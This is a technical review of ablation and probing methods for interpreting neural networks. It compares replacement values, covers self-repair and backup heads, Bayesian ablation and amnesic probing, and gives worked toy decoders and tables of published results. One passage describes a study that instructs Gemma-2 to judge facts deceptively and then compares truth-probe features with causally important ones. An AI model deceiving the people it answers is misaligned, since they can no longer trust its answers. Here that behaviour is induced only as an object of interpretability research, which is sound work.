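Published comparisons of zero and the mean conflict. Morcos and colleagues masked growing sets of feature maps (groups of units that detect the same feature at different places in an image) in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting each position in a map to its own mean, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

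The activation function probably explains much of this result. The networks used ReLU, which turns every negative value into 0, so 0 is a common value and means that a unit's feature is absent. The mean is positive, so setting a whole map to its mean puts a faint trace of the feature across every image.

In transformers, replacing a value with zero often does more damage than replacing it with its mean. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, removed parts of GPT-2 small one by one and kept each removal if it barely changed the model's predictions. On a task that involved completing three-letter acronyms, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed when they used zero. When they used the mean, they could shrink it by 33%, leaving just two attention heads and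 all the MLP layers, and still get every validation item right. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely to push later components outside their normal range.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, helps show how mean replacement differs from zeroing. A head's output is its mean plus a variation that depends on the input. Mean replacement removes only the variation, while zeroing removes both. A head that adds the same vector for every input carries no information about the input, yet zeroing it could do serious damage because later layers have adapted to that vector. This damage is relevant to whether the network can run without the part, but misleading about what the part encodes.

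This also predicts that the two methods should agree when means are close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern across seven language models. In other cases the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of mathematical word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, a difference well within the variation between test samples. Masking five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

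The choice of replacement seems to matter more when the mask covers most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resampled replacements in a transformer. Removing a small set of components gave results within seven points of each other for all three. Keeping only that set and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Masking half of a small latent layer may be closer to this second case than to removing five attention heads out of a thousand.

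In CALR, Wei and colleagues zeroed the earlier latent blocks that the model uses to generate later ones, and accuracy fell by 25.1 points. When they substituted blocks from another problem, it fell by 18.4 points. Neither replacement contains information about the current problem, and the blocks from the other problem also contain wrong information. The extra 6.7-point drop from zeroing therefore probably occurred because zeros are unlike the values the model normally receives.

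### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson proposed in 2024 to settle the choice by optimisation. Their replacement value is the constant

a* = argmin over v of the average of L(M(x; do(a := v)), M(x)),

where L measures how far the masked model's output is from the intact model's. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No total ablation can do less damage, as measured by L, than replacing the value with a*. For fixed constants, this is true by definition. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses of constants, so it can't be lower than that of a*. Since every total ablation removes all the information in a(x), Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of a* to spoofing.

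The test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11% of the loss caused by zero, 33% of that caused by the mean and 18% of that caused by resampling. So most of the damage measured with these other methods did not come from missing information. The optimal constant also gave the ranking of components closest to that from counterfactual replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

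The least damaging constant can be biased. If 70% of subjects are plural, the best constant will usually bias the network towards the plural, and the errors will fall mostly on singular subjects. The optimisation also tends to raise kappa between the masked and intact models, because it keeps their outputs close. The result is best read as a lower limit on how much the network depends on the masked part.

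In a small latent layer, the optimal constant is easy to find. For a single continuous unit, the researcher can approximate it well by traversing just ten values and keeping the one that changes the outputs least. For a discrete group, the search should cover only values that sum to 1. In both cases, the researcher should use different items to choose the constant and to count errors.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a method for making networks smaller, replaces the search with a formula. It approximates the loss around each item by a quadratic curve, with slope gₛ and curvature hₛ for item s, and gets

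c* = (Σₛ hₛaₛ − Σₛ gₛ) / Σₛ hₛ,

where aₛ is the unit's natural value on that item. If the slopes cancel out and the curvature is the same everywhere, c* is the ordinary mean. It moves away from the mean when the loss is more sensitive to the unit on some items than on others.

However, optimal ablation has not become the standard method. *MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues, compared replacement values for finding circuits, which are small sets of connections that can do a task. Optimal constants did about as well as means, and both did worse than counterfactual values. The comparison favoured counterfactual values because *MIB* also used them to evaluate the circuits. It also fitted the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson recommend fitting them together with the circuit. On a model whose true circuit was known, the same search method scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants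 and 0.73 with counterfactual values (a perfect score is 1).

Recent studies more often use one of the older replacements and check the result with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero for its main results and repeats them with the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses counterfactual values, on the grounds that both zero and the mean can push activations outside their normal range. It repeats its central analysis with zero and with the mean.

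## When units back each other up or work together

Masking a single unit can mislead if the unit's effect depends on other units, even when the replacement value is well chosen. Three very small decoders illustrate this. Each receives two units, *a* and *b*, which are either 0 or 1, and masking sets a unit to 0.

- **Copies.** Both units are 1 if the subject is plural, which is true of half the items. The decoder chooses the plural verb if either unit is 1.
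- **XOR** ("exclusive or"). Unit *a* is 1 if the subject is plural, and *b* is 1 if the verb is plural. The decoder rejects the sentence as ungrammatical if exactly one of them is 1.
- **AND.** Unit *a* is 1 if the subject is in the third person, and *b* is 1 if it is singular. The decoder adds an -s to the verb ("she walks") only if both are 1.

In the XOR and AND cases, all four combinations of values are equally common.

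| | Copies | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with *a* zeroed | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Errors with *b* zeroed | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Errors with both zeroed | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Kappa on correctness between the two single masks | undefined | 0 | 1 |

In the copy decoder, either unit is enough, so masking one changes nothing and both look useless.

Zeroing *a* in the XOR decoder makes it treat every subject as singular, so it fails on all the plural ones. Zeroing *b* makes it fail on all the plural verbs. The two sets of errors overlap exactly as much as expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. The decoder can't use either unit without the other, but a researcher might conclude from the kappa that the units do unrelated jobs.

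The AND decoder never adds an -s when either unit is zeroed. Both masks cause errors on the same 25% of items, so kappa is 1. One unit holds person and the other holds number, but a researcher might conclude from the matching errors that they hold the same information. So we can't tell what a unit encodes just from whether masking it causes the same errors as masking another unit.

Trying another replacement value helps. If we set units to 1 instead of 0, the AND decoder produces "I walks" when we mask *a* and "they walks" when we mask *b*. Each mask still causes a 25% error rate, but the errors no longer overlap (kappa is −0.33), and they show which fact each unit holds. In the copy decoder, setting either unit to 1 causes errors on every singular subject, which shows that the decoder uses both units. The XOR masks still have a kappa of 0.

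Masking both units together also helps. In the copy decoder, this does far more damage than the two single masks combined, while in the other two decoders it does less. In the XOR decoder, the second mask repairs some of the errors that the first one caused. For example, if the subject and verb are both plural, zeroing one unit makes the decoder reject a correct sentence, and zeroing both makes it accept the sentence again.

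### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a large language model can partly make up for the loss of a layer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, which the model converts into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. McGrath and colleagues compared this with the drop in the same logit when they masked the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because masking a layer also changes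 the input to every later layer.

Later layers compensated for the masked one, which is called the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. When the researchers masked attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the logit of the top answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Masking a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would therefore make it appear to contribute only about 0.3.

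Dropout was one earlier explanation for this kind of backup, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network on its own, which would have a similar effect.

They also point out that masking a part can have no effect for two reasons. A later part may make up for its loss, or a later part may always cancel its output, so that it never affected the answer. The score after masking is the same in both cases. Important parts may be more likely to have backups, so ranking parts by how much damage masking each one alone does could put some of the most important ones near the bottom.

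### Later work on self-repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) masked individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the gap between the drop in direct effect and the drop in the logit. If masking removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

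They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. For some words the compensation exceeded the loss, so masking a head made the model better. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Part of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Before converting the running total into logits, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the total, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow, even though no other part has taken over the head's job. On average, this offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, although Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide. The effect can be especially strong when the head's output is replaced with zero, because this can change the total's length considerably.

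Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Masking the head also stops the neuron from subtracting the 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that opposition of this kind explains apparent self-repair in general. In their four true-or-false models, they set the one or two most important neurons to a series of doses λ, from 1 (the natural value) to −1 (the value on the opposite input) and beyond, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. If a component is a backup that switches on when something fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it opposes the important neurons all along, its contribution should follow a straight line,

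E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the values at two intermediate doses to within 9% of the component's range in the median case. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B lowered the score for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal, this neuron began to raise the score instead, by as much as 3.9.

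This is strong evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and used only one main task. They also tested GPT-2 small on Li and Janson's name-completion task, in which the model must supply the name that has appeared only once. Of the ten attention heads they could test, seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the true-or-false task. That is much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

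### Masking again after the first mask

Backup heads are best documented in the name-completion task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures performance on this task as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. Masking the three heads that do most to supply the right name reduced this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss. Masking all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the combined total from masking each one alone.

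To find such backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* masks each candidate head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

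The paper also proves that no score based on single units in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. For example, if the copy decoder had a third unit that it ignored completely, masking any one of the three with zero would have no effect.

The real backup heads were already partly active in the intact model, where they added 0.57 to the margin. This rose to 1.68 after the researchers removed the main heads, and the backup heads responded more as more of the main heads were removed. This fits a gradual response like the one Ahmad and colleagues describe at least as well as it fits a switch. The method also needs a researcher to specify which heads to remove first. In tests on other mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

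### Restoring one part at a time

A researcher can restore one part to a broken network instead of removing one part from a working one. If both units of the copy decoder are masked, restoring either one reduces the error rate from 50% to 0%. In the AND and XOR decoders, restoring one unit leaves the error rate unchanged.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The experiments ran GPT-2 small on the name-completion task and on corrupted prompts with three different names, where no repeated name reveals the answer. Removing one of the main heads from a normal run, by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted run, reduced the margin by only 0.294. Restoring the same head's normal value in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.575, more than any other head did. The heads that detect repeated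 names showed the opposite pattern. Removing them did harm, but restoring one of them alone did almost nothing, because it needs other heads to use its output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both tests to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They labeled a connection AND if only removal detects it, OR if only restoration detects it, and additive if both do. As a check, they removed one or two randomly chosen connections to the same component, and repeated this 30 times.

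- For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one.
- For OR connections, removing one did little damage, because another could replace it.
- For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The OR connections into a component nearly always came from parts with the same known function, while the AND connections typically came from parts with different functions. Copies and AND units are therefore reasonable models of what happens in a real network. This scheme has no separate category for XOR. It would count as AND if judged by accuracy, because removing one unit lowers accuracy and restoring one does not raise it.

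### How many masks are enough

The damage from masking a set of units is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. With *n* units there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such terms, or 26 for five units and 1,048,555 for twenty.

These interactions can outweigh the individual effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that masking the 26 heads known to be involved in the name-completion task reduced the margin by 4.75, but masking all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are present but push the model towards the wrong name when the 26 are masked.

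Masking every pair is a natural compromise, since twenty units form only 190 pairs, but it can miss information held by three or more units. If three units hold the same bit and any one of them suffices, masking any two changes nothing. Measures of shared information have a similar limit. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes three features that are informative only when all three are known, and one family of interaction scores gives zero for every pair of them.

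Information theorists call the copy case redundancy and the XOR case synergy. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out that a common measure, interaction information, is synergy minus redundancy, so it is zero when both are present in equal amounts.

### A distribution over masks

If a layer is small enough, a researcher can try every mask. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* and turned the results into a probability distribution over masks. An ordinary masking experiment measures how well the network does with a given mask, while this distribution shows how likely each mask is to have been in place, given that the network succeeded.

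A mask *m* has a 1 for every unit it keeps and a 0 for every unit it zeroes. All masks start out equally likely. If *p(m)* is the network's accuracy with mask *m*, the probability of the mask given success is

P(m | success) = [p(m) / (1 − p(m))] / Σ [p(m′) / (1 − p(m′))],

where the sum covers all masks. Bayes' rule would normally use *p(m)* itself, but then a mask with 95% accuracy would be less than twice as likely as one with 50%. With the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), it is 19 times as likely. Nam and colleagues chose the odds partly because the results agreed better with other measures, so the exact probabilities depend on that choice.

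The three small decoders show what the distribution adds. Suppose that a decoder reaches 95% accuracy whenever it has the information it needs, since the odds would be infinite at 100%. The other accuracies follow from the error table.

| | Copies | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a successful mask keeps *b* | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| The same, if it keeps *a* | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
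| The same, if it zeroes *a* | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance of *b* | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

In the copy decoder, *b* matters only when *a* is masked, so masking a single unit could not have shown this dependence. The XOR and AND decoders share the opposite pattern, in which *b* matters only when *a* is intact, and they can be distinguished only by the errors themselves.

The last row uses Nam and colleagues' measure of a unit's importance, 1 − H(q), where q is the probability that a successful mask keeps the unit and

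H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A unit's importance is 0 if successful masks keep it half the time, as they would if it were irrelevant. It is 1 if they always keep the unit, or always remove it because it interferes. The sum of all units' importance measures how distributed a task is over the layer.

### Bayesian ablation in a semantic network

Nam and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts features of 350 animals. The network receives an animal and one of 36 tasks, each of which specifies the kind of feature to predict. For "elephant" and the task "category", the correct output is "is an animal". The researchers masked the 24 units that represent the task and repeated the analysis on ten separately trained networks.

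A unit's importance was correlated with its activation (r = 0.66), but many units with high activations had low importance. The method itself produces some of this correlation, because activations lie between 0 and 1 and zeroing a unit that is already near 0 changes almost nothing. For the same reason, this analysis can't detect when a task depends on a unit being off.

The measure of how widely a task is distributed across units also helped explain the order in which the networks learned tasks. The tasks they learned early relied on more units. The measure's correlation with learning order was 0.75, compared with 0.57 for the plain sum of the activations.

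Nam and colleagues calculated how much a successful mask reveals about the task, to find out whether units serve one task or several. Knowing whether the mask kept one given unit reduced uncertainty about the task by only about 4.2%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 82.6%. If all 36 tasks are equally likely, that is about 0.2 bits for one unit and 4.3 of a possible 5.2 bits for the mask. Nam and colleagues infer that tasks rely on groups of units and that most units are polysemantic, meaning they take part in several tasks. This is plausible, but a unit that no task needs would also reveal little, so the low figure for single units does not show polysemanticity without the importance scores.

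Nam and colleagues also measured how far units depend on each other by comparing the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the entropies of single units. The two would be equal if successful masks kept or removed each unit independently. The difference averaged 4.62%, and they conclude that units mostly work separately. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because irrelevant units lower it. The two copies alone would give a difference of 9.4%. In a layer with 22 irrelevant units, they would give only 0.7%, even though they back each other up just as well. An average of 4.62% over 24 units could therefore include strong dependence within a few small groups.

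Trying every mask soon becomes too expensive.

| Units | Masks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Analyzing 24 units took nearly 100 GPU-hours, and each extra unit doubles the number of masks, so 30 units would take about 6,400 hours. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a second network to sample masks in proportion to their odds of success. It needed about 1% of the computing time and came close to the exact distribution, though small but statistically significant differences remained on most tasks. Training such a sampler also gets harder as the number of units grows.

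None of this is necessary for the five-unit latent layers of Nastase and Merlo's sentence networks, because running all 32 masks on their 798 test sentences takes only 25,536 passes through the decoder. The researcher should still keep the answer to every item, because the mask distribution leaves out everything about the errors except how many there were.

In a larger layer, a typical mask removes half of the units if all masks start out equally likely. Many of the resulting vectors will be unlike anything the decoder received in training, so some of the apparent dependence between units may come from the unfamiliar input.

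### Masking part of a unit's range

The masks so far removed a unit completely. That may remove too much if different values of one unit serve different purposes, as the traversal experiments on verb alternations suggested. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower mask on language models that classify texts, for example as sport or business news.

Researchers selected the units with the highest activations for each class, and many units were selected for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top units for positive film reviews were also top units for negative ones. But each unit's activations for a given class roughly followed a bell curve, and in many of the selected units the curves for different classes overlapped only a little.

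The researchers calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's values on texts of the target class. They then set the unit to zero only when its value fell within 2.5σ of μ, a range that covers about 99% of a bell curve. For comparison, they zeroed the same units on every text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target class and the other classes.

| Model and dataset | Whole unit: target | Whole unit: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
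|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The narrower range mask damaged the target class almost as much as the whole-unit mask did, and it damaged the other classes less. It also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range masks and to about 12 with whole-unit masks. In BERT, however, neither mask meaningfully reduced accuracy on the other classes, and in GPT-2 on news topics, the range mask reduced the model's confidence on those classes more than the whole-unit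 mask did. In Llama, even the range mask severely damaged the other classes.

These results support the view that a whole unit can be the wrong piece to remove. But the design itself produces some of the selectivity. A range mask changes a unit on nearly every text of the target class and on fewer texts of the other classes, so it would tend to hurt the target class more even if the values in that range had no special connection to that class. The mask is also only a partial ablation, because whether it zeroes the unit depends on the input.

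For a fairer comparison, the researcher could count how many units the range mask sets to zero on each text, then zero the same number of randomly chosen units on that text. If random masking hurt performance on the target class just as much, the range mask would mainly be a way of picking out texts of that class. If random masking did much less damage, this would be better evidence that the model uses those particular values to recognise the class.

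## Whether probes and masking point to the same units

In the range-mask experiments, researchers picked units by how strongly they responded to a class and then masked them. This way of picking units works only if the units that carry information about a class are also the ones the network uses to recognise it. Probes identify units that carry the information, while masking identifies units that affect the network's answer. Several studies have used both methods on the same network to see how far the two sets of units overlap.

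### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on labelled examples, records the activations and fits a classifier that predicts the label from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues created ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. In one task, the probe predicts whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. The subject nouns in the test set never appear as subjects in training, so the probe can't just memorise them.

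A probe can predict the subject's number without detecting anything specific to the subject. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the most common number among the nouns. A classifier given only a sentence's words, without their order, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe can also learn the property on its own instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks as a guard against this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

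On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

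Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the control task trivially easy.

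A probe on a small latent layer may be able to learn almost any grouping of the inputs. The five-unit sentence networks sorted agreement sentences into 14 clusters, one per pattern. There are 16,384 ways to divide 14 patterns between two labels. If each cluster were a single point, with no special alignment between them, a linear probe could learn 4,760 of these divisions perfectly, or 29%. A flexible enough probe could learn them all. Decoding "plural subject" from such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents grammatical number itself.

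A probe that is highly accurate at every layer does not help locate a property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes such a probe in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. The probe's accuracy was at its ceiling in every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

### Selective units in image networks

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with masking in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, four networks trained on ImageNet photos. It used 50 classes for AlexNet, such as bookcases and juncos (small birds), and eight for the others.

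For each class, the researchers calculated two numbers for every unit in a layer. Selectivity is the unit's average activation on images of the class minus its average on images of other classes. Magnitude is its average activation on all images. They split the units into four groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe on each group to predict the class. Then they set all the units in each group to zero, one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

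Probes did best on the groups with extreme selectivity in either direction, because a unit that responds to everything except juncos is about as useful to a probe as one that responds only to juncos. Masking the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage, usually far more than masking its neighbours, but masking the groups selective *against* the class did no harm. The units that mattered under masking therefore filled only a small part of the region where probes did well.

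This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups mattered too, and in MobileNetV2 the highly active groups were consistently important. The layer with the largest effect also depended on the class. Zeroing the key group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places. "Junco" never fell more than 60 places and depended most on the second-to-last layer.

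Some of this difference comes from using zero as the replacement value. Zeroing changes a very active unit far more than a barely active one, which favors active units in the masking test but not in the probing test. The units selective against juncos may already be nearly inactive on photos of juncos, and Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on photos of the class itself. The network could therefore rely on that inactivity without the test showing it. To find out, a researcher could set these units to their average value on other classes, or count how many photos of other birds the masked network classifies as juncos.

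### What a unit responds to and what it affects

Neuroscientists call the inputs a cell responds to its receptive field, and its effects on later processing its projective field. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to artificial networks. In the toy decoder from the first section, units *a* and *b* both stored the subject's number, but the decoder gave *b* a weight of 0. Their receptive fields are identical, so a probe can't distinguish them, even though *b* has no projective field.

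Melander and colleagues measure a unit's contribution, which combines the two. The simplest version is

cⱼ = hⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the unit's activation and ∂y/∂hⱼ is the rate at which the output y changes with it. In the toy decoder, this is the unit's value times its weight, so *b* contributes 0. For most of their experiments they used a related method, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps so that the contributions add up to the output.

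Researchers calculated the contributions of channels (feature maps) in ResNet-50 for 50,000 images and trained a sparse autoencoder to find sets of channels that tend to contribute together. They found sets from the activations in the same way for comparison. Fewer channels had to be masked to remove a class when they were chosen by contribution rather than activation. For black widow spiders, masking 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. Contributions would be expected to predict the effect of masking because they measure a channel's effect. Masking was still a useful test because the contributions rely on gradients, which describe small changes, while a mask makes a large one. Contributions also worked better than activations in a vision transformer, though masking was less effective there overall.

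In language models, too, the features that align with a probe can differ from those that affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to judge them deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though that is about 20 times the number expected by chance. Removing features that were high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

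The probe's list did not factor in how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both activation and alignment, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. As in the image networks, the effect of masking a part depended on its activity as well as on the information a probe could read from it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports a similar problem with single neurons: two probe-based rankings were worse than a ranking made without a probe at finding the neurons a model uses.

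### Removing everything a linear probe can read

A property may be spread over so many units that masking a few of them leaves most of it in place. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of using probes to decide what to remove and then observing the network's behaviour.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe uses.
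3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probe is hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations.

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT's final 768-number word representations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The intact model was right 94% of the time, because its input included the word it was predicting. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

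| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
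| Phrase endings | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to tell whether the two are related.

Two controls weaken the result for grammatical relations. Removing 738 random directions out of 768 did nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information in the second case. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points,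 compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

Later work has made the removal more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with the original procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. This did not happen with the two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE.

Many researchers remove only the first direction that a probe finds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this is a poor test of whether a representation matters, because most of the information remains. After removing one direction from small sequence models, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On two tasks that require keeping track of a running state, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%.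 Repeated removal, up to 100 of 128 directions, reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

The same check applies to a latent layer. If zeroing unit 2 of a sentence network changes no answers, the researcher should train a new probe for the subject's number on the other four units. If the new probe succeeds, those units still encode number, so the unchanged answers don't show that the decoder can work without it.

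### Speech models and matched random masks

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, tested the same neurons by decoding and by masking in models that accept speech. In each recording, someone describes a standard picture of a kitchen scene, and the model classifies the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. The main recordings come from the Pitt corpus. The researchers used 297 of them to choose neurons and another 107, from different speakers, to test the masks. The models received speech, a transcript or both, and some transcripts marked pauses and hesitations. Five of the eight models were reliable enough to analyse.

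For each model and type of input, the researchers took 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. They compared how often each neuron was active for the two groups. One mask contained the 0.5% of neurons whose activity was most skewed towards healthy speakers, and another contained the 0.5% most skewed towards impaired speakers. The 24 masks each contained between about 2,200 and 23,600 neurons. Zeroing the neurons in a "healthy" mask should push the model towards classifying speakers as impaired.

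Zeroing thousands of neurons will usually change something, so Zhao and colleagues compared each real mask with K = 20 random masks that had the same number of neurons in every layer. If x is the effect of the real mask, and ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random masks' effects, the test statistic is

t = (x − ȳ) / (s √(1 + 1/K)),

with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a prediction-interval test, which asks whether x could plausibly be the effect of one more random mask. The 1 under the root accounts for the variation between single masks, and 1/K for the uncertainty in their average. With 20 random masks, the real one has to lie about 2.14 standard deviations from their mean to reach p = 0.05.

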